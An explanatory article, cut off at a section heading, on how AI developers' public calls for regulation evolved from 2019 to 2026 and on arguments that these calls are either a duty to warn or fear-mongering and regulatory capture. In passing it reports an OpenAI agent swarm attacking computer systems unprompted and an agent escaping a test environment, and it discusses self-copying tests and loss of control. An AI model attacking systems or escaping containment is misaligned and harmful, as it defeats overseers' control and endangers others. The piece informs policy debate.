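# AI developers' calls for regulation: sharing decisions with society, or spreading panic?

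## What AI developers have asked governments to do, 2019 to 2026

Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, have warned the public that their own technology is dangerous and have asked governments to regulate it. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their models are used in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A call for regulation is a public request by a frontier developer, its leaders or its staff for binding rules on AI development, including the company's own. The warnings go back to 2019. The requests for rules became far more frequent, and more demanding, between July and November 2026.

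Businesses seldom ask for limits on themselves, and people disagree about how to interpret it when AI developers do. Some think that anyone who foresees a serious danger has a duty to warn the public and share the high-stakes decisions with it. Others see fear-mongering, advertising, or an attempt to gain protection from smaller competitors. Still others find the warnings sound but do not want the companies to write the rules. Judging among these views depends on what the companies asked for, which varied a good deal by year and by company.

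### The calls of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the leaders of two rival companies published separate calls for limits on AI within hours of each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and some control over the pace of the whole field. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wrote that keeping people in control was both the reason to go on building AI and the reason to limit it.

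Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), a column for the news site Axios, that Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, had endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that week that "there is no path forward without regulation."

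Much of this concerns existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many critics would rather see governments start with immediate harms, those AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation, fraud and lost jobs. Another complaint is regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. VandeHei and Allen reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies can afford such rules and startups cannot.

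### From GPT-2 to the extinction statement, 2019 to 2023

The first dispute of this kind was over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and that is weak by today's standards. It was trained to predict the next word in text from some eight million web pages, and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of passable prose. OpenAI held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It first released a version less than a tenth that size, then larger ones in May and August while it watched for misuse. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

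At that point, OpenAI suggested only that governments consider tracking the spread and capabilities of such systems more systematically. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, still publicly accused OpenAI of hyping its model, spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper while at OpenAI, left with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021.

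Altman made the first prominent request for binding law on 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He told the senators that if the technology went wrong, it could go quite wrong. When Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capability and could revoke licences. He also asked for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other machines, and for audits by independent experts.

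Six days later he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international version of the idea. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, for the most powerful AI projects. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. It would not cover projects below a high capability threshold. They also raised the possibility of a yearly cap on the growth of frontier AI capability, and said that the public should have strong oversight of the most powerful systems, though they did not yet know how.

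On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other ...". Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed, along with hundreds of academics, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement contains no request for any particular law, which is surely part of why so many people could sign it.

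### From disclosure to mandatory testing, 2025 to June 2026

For a while after that, the most concrete legal requests were modest. Amodei later explained Anthropic's reasoning in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed them and created pointless paperwork. Anthropic instead favored transparency laws that would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical safety incidents, so that later laws could be based on evidence. It supported SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025, and SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026, and it argued for a similar federal standard.

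In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 38-page essay that was mostly a warning. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column quoted its main predictions at length. Amodei wrote that AI might disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, that there was a serious risk of a major biological attack with casualties in the millions, and that AI companies were themselves a tier of risk, since they could use their products to manipulate enormous numbers of users. He was cautious about legislation. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that he repeatedly insisted that rules should spare smaller companies that do not work at the frontier.

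Amodei had dropped this caution by 10 June, when he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay in which he wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency. He cited as evidence Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much damage frontier systems could do to computer security. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. Frontier models should have to pass technical tests, he argued, and the government should be able to stop or reverse the release of any that failed. President Trump had already signed an executive order on AI, and Amodei wanted it to go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). With the essay, Anthropic issued a draft legislative proposal on testing and a framework on job losses. The framework addressed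 this immediate harm in some detail, with measures including wage insurance and capital accounts.

OpenAI had its own blueprint that month. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, the blueprint's chief requirements included evaluations for severe risks and transparency reports that outsiders could compare between companies. OpenAI also wanted a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates frontier models.

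### Summer and autumn 2026

Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his proposal on 14 July. He wanted a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms with their funding and under government supervision. Technical experts would staff the AI version, industry would fund it and the US government would oversee it. Hassabis described current AI-related cyber risks as an early warning of worse to come, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026).

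By then, Altman had proposed a third plan in the *Financial Times*, closer to the IAEA-style body he had suggested in 2023. A mid-July edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the three plans. The executives agreed that outsiders should examine frontier models before public release, that the United States should lead, and that the rules should apply only to the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. They disagreed about who should oversee the models. Amodei wanted a federal agency with a veto from the start, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body that would begin with voluntary reviews, and Altman wanted an international forum.

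Two weeks later, employees of frontier companies launched *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that 1,134 people had signed by the launch on 28 July, and the count later reached 1,171. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni counted 394 signatories from OpenAI and credited Wang, a safety researcher there until October, with coining "pacing" in this sense.

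The petition's signatories asked for the means to pace AI development in case it proved necessary. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down that summer, though the petition is easy to misreport that way. ABC13 Houston ran CNN's story on it under the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which describes quite a different request.

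On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, chiefly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being told to. He had thought little of such ideas in 2023 because he believed the models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the direction.

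On 21 September OpenAI followed with *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, calling for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. Altman argued for shared standards at the UN Security Council the same month. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In his second essay, nine weeks later, Amodei tried to move from promises to an outline for legislation.

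### How much each request would bind

The requests differ in how much they would restrict developers and in whether the restrictions would be laws or voluntary commitments. The table lists them from least to most restrictive, with the international body last because its powers would depend on what governments agreed to give it.

| Request | Who asked, and when | Law or voluntary agreement |
|---|---|---|
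| Transparency: disclose tests and safety procedures, report incidents | Anthropic from 2025; OpenAI in June 2026 | Law |
| Testing and audits by outsiders | Altman in May 2023; Amodei in June and November 2026; Hassabis in July 2026 | Law for Altman and Amodei; voluntary at first for Hassabis |
| Embedded evaluators | Amodei in September and November 2026 | Anthropic volunteered; law for the other companies |
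| Power to block a release | Altman in May 2023, through licences; Amodei in June and November 2026 | Law |
| Limits on the pace or level of capability | OpenAI in May 2023 and November 2026; Amodei in September and November 2026 | Agreement among developers for OpenAI; law for Amodei by November |
| International body | OpenAI in May 2023; Altman in mid-2026 | Agreement between governments, with voluntary steps first in the 2023 version |

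A transparency law lets a company build and sell what it likes, so long as it discloses required information about it. Even so, developers' requests for these laws grew broader. Earlier proposals covered models on commercial release, but in November Amodei asked for a risk assessment every time a company begins to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents, and the most sensitive information would go to evaluators or regulators. Covering internal use matters because a developer may use a powerful model for months before any customer sees it.

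**Testing and audits.** Amodei's June version would require tests of models above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or one of several private firms that the government authorises and inspects. Economists call the second arrangement a regulatory market. Developers would also have to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, against theft. Hassabis's plan would involve similar tests, but they would be voluntary in the early years.

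An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He regarded this as the step that makes every other promise verifiable. In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei called on governments to require those rivals to do the same. In November he made this requirement the third element of his proposed law.

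**Power to block.** Under the licence Altman described to the Senate in 2023, a developer above the threshold would need permission to operate at all. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block a model's release after a bad test result, but only for the four listed dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism. Stanton quotes him as saying in November that government should also be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments", through a defined administrative process that would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Hassabis suggested a more gradual approach, in which the reviews he proposed might over time become a condition for market access.

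Developers' requests to limit the pace of AI development are their boldest and also their vaguest. Amodei's November outline proposes two measures. The first is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days, according to VandeHei and Allen, before using a markedly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic had already imposed a 14-day wait on itself. The second is a law to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei still called a full stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he did not want authoritarian states to develop advanced AI first.

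OpenAI's proposal of the same day would limit AI's capability without setting a timetable. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds for how far AI may exceed people, and each developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing the next one. The thresholds could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a better predictor has a lower score.

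Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, and they left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Their proposal was much weaker on enforcement than the licensing agency Altman had proposed to the Senate three and a half years earlier.

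Calls from others besides OpenAI are also vague. Less than two weeks before the November calls, Anton Leicht wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that pacing differs from a pause because it means choosing a speed, faster or slower as security allows, and that "no one knows what that means" in operational terms. Amodei's waiting period has a specific length that a legislator could write into a bill, but the published accounts give no comparable figure for his request to moderate the rate of progress across the industry.

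Amodei did say how the federal law should relate to other laws. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, is contentious in Washington because some earlier bills would have blocked state AI rules without creating federal ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), quotes Amodei's position that a federal bill should be mainly a floor, with states "free to go further in most areas". Amodei also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through negligence, even if they have complied with every AI rule.

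In 2023, OpenAI proposed an international authority that would be built in stages. Companies would adopt parts of its regime voluntarily, individual countries would then put them into law, and an international inspectorate would follow. The forum Altman proposed in 2026 would give countries and companies a stronger incentive to join. It would certify them as well as safety standards, and those that stayed outside could lose access to frontier models and to markets. Amodei has asked for a looser arrangement in which the United States and China coordinate directly on safety. He would combine this with strict export controls on the chips and manufacturing equipment that China needs to catch up.

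## The case that developers owe the public a warning and a say

### Developers see the dangers first

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls a night in mid-2023 when a research project called RLSlow produced its first convincing results. They suggested that OpenAI could train language models to reason at length before answering, and that the method would keep working at larger scale. Pachocki and a colleague stayed at the office, wondering how to alert people that machines meaningfully smarter than humans would exist within their lifetimes. The public first saw a model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024, more than a year later.

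The argument that developers have a duty to warn is based on delays like this. Developers learn what a model can do while they train it and use it internally, often months before anyone outside. If they keep quiet, voters and legislators have to make decisions based on products that are already out of date. In many countries, manufacturers have a similar legal duty to warn buyers of dangers that the maker knows about and the buyer cannot see.

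In his June essay, Amodei called it his duty as an AI leader to be transparent about the risks. He rejected the conclusion of some people in the industry that AI needed better marketing, writing that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real, and that their concern is "democratic accountability working as it should". He also defended his predictions of job losses as giving governments and employers a chance to prepare. But he added that public concern had to lead to solutions and not to "formless anger and violence".

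Some people who had kept quiet later regretted it. Mowshowitz collected several such admissions in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, the first from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who said he had been holding back. A pseudonymous commentator, QC, had said little in public, partly to avoid needlessly panicking people. The philosopher Seth Lazar, once a prominent sceptic, wrote that the evidence since GPT-4 had vindicated the people who warned about loss of control and that sceptics like him had been wrong. He still doubts that AI will cause human extinction.

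A warning is much more useful if other people can check it. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do the right thing by human standards.) His figure is a personal judgement that outsiders cannot test, but other experts can examine and dispute test results and incident reports. So the duty to warn is a good argument for transparency laws and outside evaluators, but a weaker one for any particular limit on how fast AI is developed. Sincere warnings can also be premature, as OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 seem to have been.

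### Consent to a shared risk

People who read a warning label can decide not to buy the product, but they cannot opt out of an existential risk. If Hubinger is right, everyone alive faces a risk of more than one in ten, whether or not they have ever used a chatbot, while the profits go mostly to the companies' owners and staff. Many people therefore think that a warning is not enough, and that those exposed to a serious risk are entitled to a say in whether anyone takes it.

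The developers' leaders have said much the same. Amodei wrote in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, contrasted a future where a small group holds power with one where people share it more widely. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that society's choices should steer AI, and that he feared a few companies would steer it instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

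The same principle applies in medicine, where a surgeon needs the patient's informed consent even for an operation the surgeon is sure will help. Consent is harder to apply to a risk that everyone shares, because if each person had a veto, nobody could build a dam or a power station. Democracies let elected bodies decide for everyone, usually after a public inquiry. The consent argument therefore supports a public decision procedure for AI, but it does not imply that the public must choose caution. People with incurable diseases have a stake in fast progress, and a well-informed electorate might vote for it.

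If this argument is right, developers owe the public more than they have offered. Having a say normally includes being able to refuse, but Amodei describes stopping as undesirable and invites the public to help decide how AI is built and how fast. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic. It is also unclear which public would get to decide, since the law he outlines is American and about 24 in every 25 people live outside the United States.

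### Why no company wants to slow down alone

Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees this as the only way to stay at the frontier. But he does not think greatly accelerating such research is the right thing for researchers to do collectively. Experts cited in Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* gave a similar explanation for the July petition. They said a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the signatories wanted a neutral body to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

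A simple example with two companies, A and B, shows how this can happen. Each company chooses to pace its work or to race. The payoffs below are invented numbers that stand for everything a company cares about, and higher is better.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A by 1 in either case, so A will race. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because a company that trusts its rival to keep a promise gains by breaking its own.

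If a government imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that races, racing alone yields 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from pacing. Racing against another racer yields 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 from pacing against a racer. Pacing is now the better choice whatever the other company does, so both pace and get 3. Neither incurs the penalty, and both are better off than they were without the law. A company could therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow on its own.

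This result depends on enforcement. The expected penalty for racing has to be larger than its advantage, which is 1. If the penalty is 2 and the government catches racers with probability q, the expected penalty is 2q, so the law works only if q is more than one half. If the government catches one racer in four, the penalty has to be more than 4. This is a good reason to want embedded evaluators, who would make cheating easier to detect.

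Foreign rivals are a bigger problem. If competition from a foreign developer beyond the reach of the law reduces each company's payoff from pacing by 2.5, mutual pacing gives each company only 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. That is less than the 1 each would get if both raced, so neither would want the law. The penalty needed to make them pace also rises, from just over 1 to just over 3.5. This helps explain why developers who ask for a domestic law also want agreements with other governments or controls on chip exports.

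The example also assumes that the companies choose only once. In practice they face each other repeatedly, and could agree that if one ever races, the other will race from then on. A company that breaks this agreement gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. With these payoffs, the threat is enough to deter racing as long as each company values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. But the agreement works only if each company can see what the other is doing and neither believes that a single round might settle the contest for good, which people who worry about recursive self-improvement often fear. A private agreement may also conflict with competition law. Amodei noted in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

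The most doubtful number in the table is the 4 for racing alone. A company that thought an unsafe race could kill everyone, including its own staff, might not prefer winning the race to both companies pacing. If racing alone is worth only 2, each company does best by copying the other. It paces if its rival paces (3 against 2) and races if its rival races (1 against 0). The companies then need good evidence that the other is pacing, but no penalties. OpenAI's leaders wrote, as Constantin reported, that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. If they and their rivals all mean this, they would mainly need verification, and penalties would matter mostly for companies that don't share the view.

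The table also shows payoffs only for the two companies, so a pact that protects the public from a catastrophe could look the same as a cartel that holds back better products to protect its profits.

Companies sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI told the public that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. These slowdowns were short, and Amodei acknowledged that the waiting period Anthropic has adopted is much shorter than the one he had called for. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for self-improving AI, welcomed voluntary slowdowns in September but wrote that "it's hard to rely on all actors to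 do them as necessary".

### How much a costly request proves

Defenders of the developers argue that when a company asks for limits on its own business, its request deserves some credence because the company may lose money as a result. American courts reason in much the same way. They usually exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for some that damage the speaker's own interests, because people rarely say such things unless they believe them.

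A company's call for regulation is stronger evidence of sincerity the less often an insincere company would make the same call. Suppose a company that truly fears its technology would ask for regulation 80% of the time, and an opportunistic one 40% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after hearing the request, put the probability that the company is sincere at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two in three. But if regulation would help the opportunistic company enough that it too would ask 80% of the time, the probability should stay at one in two.

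Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei called for a slower race while his company, Anthropic, was winning it, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A speed limit holds back the leader, but it can also make it harder for others to catch up. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

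A developer also gives up very little by asking for regulation until somebody acts on the request. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Individuals who give something up can therefore be more convincing than their employers. Jacob Coxon left a research job at Anthropic that month, saying that it and OpenAI were racing to self-improving superintelligence and that neither was acting responsibly. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, though he thought Anthropic was trying its best. Even then, a sacrifice is evidence only that a person believes the warning, and a sincere person can be mistaken about the technology.

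### "If you believe it, stop"

Many people who hear these warnings wonder why the companies don't stop. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) compared Altman's November statement to a headline in the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and added, "If only there was someone who could do something about it."

Amodei answered this objection in his second pacing essay, citing AI's great benefits, his belief that it can be built safely, and his worry that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first. He had explained that worry in June, writing that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and that autocrats could use AI to make repression permanent.

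This is a serious argument against the United States stopping alone, but a much less convincing reason for Anthropic to continue. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would still be building frontier models in the United States, and China would not obviously get there first. Amodei justifies his company with what he calls the Race to the Top, the idea that a careful and successful company will pull its rivals towards better practices. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies become much more interested in that practice.

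Amodei concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic reduces overall risk depends on which effect is larger, and he offers his own judgement of its record rather than a measurement. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, but expects the company to have a lead of less than a month when the most dangerous stage arrives. That would leave very little time for safety work, and gaining a lead that allows time for it is one of the main reasons for a cautious company to race.

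The claim about authoritarian states also assumes that they would keep going if others slowed down. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Chinese officials could say the same about America, which would put the two governments in the position of the two companies in the table. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described Amodei's plan for an alliance of democracies as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". There is some reason to doubt that China is set on racing. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* cites Xi Jinping's statement that AI must be "secure and controllable" as a sign that China may be more security-minded about AI than the United States, but a phrase in a speech is thin evidence of what a government would do with a lead. *On restraining AI development for the sake of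 safety* takes the case for restraint seriously, but still warns that slowing down could unwisely cede ground to authoritarian regimes and that many international schemes would concentrate power.

Who builds superintelligence first matters much less if nobody can control it, so Amodei's reply depends heavily on his belief that safe development is possible. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Both can be true, since a problem can be solvable before anyone has solved it. But Amodei's promise to stop if he changed his mind would be worth more if he said what evidence would change it, and if someone with less to lose than Anthropic judged that evidence.

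The benefits of AI are a stronger reason to avoid a permanent stop than to keep the current pace. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and for patients like him a delay can be as bad as a ban. Yet Amodei wants to slow down, and thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He evidently accepts that some delay is worth the harm it causes, so he and many of his critics disagree about how much delay is justified.

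Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems and stopping rogue agents. This is plausible for computer security, where defenders can use a strong model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get one as good. But the argument is somewhat circular, because the same race produces the models that people need defending against. Pachocki warns that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

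Anthropic has argued that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one, according to an account from Fudan University. In a discussion of *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional account of a unilateral pause on the forum LessWrong, one writer disagrees. The writer thinks it far from obvious that worse actors would simply move ahead, and expects the shock of a unilateral pause to have a huge impact. Stopping would certainly be a more credible warning than any essay, because the company would have to make a sacrifice. But the company would also lose its knowledge of the newest models and much of its influence over rivals. No frontier developer has paused for longer than a few months, so both sides are guessing about the effects.

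### The Asilomar precedent

People who think scientists can spot a danger early and restrain themselves most often point to the Asilomar conference of 1975. AI researchers had it in mind when they met at the same Californian conference centre in 2017 and drew up principles that Hassabis and many others signed.

The 1975 meeting was about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack objected that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance,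 and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

About 140 people met at Asilomar the following February, most of them biologists, with a few lawyers and physicians. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The most dangerous ones, such as copying DNA from highly infectious microbes, would have to wait. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines with four levels of physical containment. Scientists who broke them could lose their NIH funding, while private companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills but passed none. The NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few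 years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

The precedent is awkward for AI developers, because Berg and his colleagues stopped first and worked out the rules afterwards. They kept to the pause for seven months, although they were ambitious rivals and faced no penalty for breaking it. But they had much less to lose than AI developers do. The pause covered a few kinds of experiment in a small number of laboratories, mostly at universities, and Genentech, the first company to commercialise the technique, did not exist until 1976. When lasting rules came, a funder enforced them by being able to withhold money, which is close to the penalty in the two-company example.

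Asilomar was a poor model for giving the public a say. The organisers invited journalists, but almost everyone who took part in the decisions was an expert, and many of them wanted to do the experiments. They limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that year that the scientists were making public policy in private. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and democracy at Harvard, and her colleagues have argued that this agenda let scientists decide which risks counted before anyone else could speak.

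The public got more of a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a laboratory for riskier experiments. In the summer of 1976 the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend such work, and appointed a panel of residents who did not do this kind of research. The panel heard months of testimony from scientists on both sides. It recommended allowing the work with some safeguards beyond those of the NIH, and the council made them law in February 1977.

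Berg continued to defend Asilomar, but he doubted it would work everywhere. In 2008 he wrote that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the wider public as early as possible, because it will be too late once company scientists dominate a field.

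## The case that the calls spread fear and protect large companies

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its policy work, published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*), and described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". His practical advice was milder. He wanted companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

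David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Two weeks earlier, California's governor had signed SB 53, the transparency law that Anthropic supported. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, an investor who co-founded LinkedIn, defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

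By the summer of 2026, Sacks had left his White House post but still led the president's science and technology council, and his objections became more specific as Anthropic asked for more. In August he said that a federal agency for frontier models would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China accepted no such constraint. According to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Sacks said that Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while he and his allies thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

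### Two claims in one accusation

The charge of regulatory capture through fear-mongering combines two claims, that the fear is unfounded and that the rules would favour established companies. Either can be true without the other. The rules against a real danger can still mostly help the largest companies, and a groundless scare could lead to a rule that hurts only those companies, such as a needless limit on how quickly the most capable models can be developed. Critics who call this a "strategy" are also alleging bad faith, which neither claim depends on.

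Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and taught Altman at Stanford, criticized both the fear of extinction and the proposals for licensing. In an October 2023 interview with the *Australian Financial Review*, he said it was a bad idea that AI could make humans extinct, and another bad idea that burdensome licensing would make AI safer. He thought combining them would produce a colossally foolish policy. He also accused some large technology companies of stoking fears of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI.

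In September 2026, President Trump agreed that the calls spread fear but came close to rejecting the claim that they protect large companies. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first pacing essay, Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and compared the fears to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). But he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Sacks, by contrast, thinks the rules would make Anthropic richer. A single law could not both ruin and protect the same company, although strict rules might ruin a company that lenient ones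 would protect.

### Why some experts think the fear is unfounded

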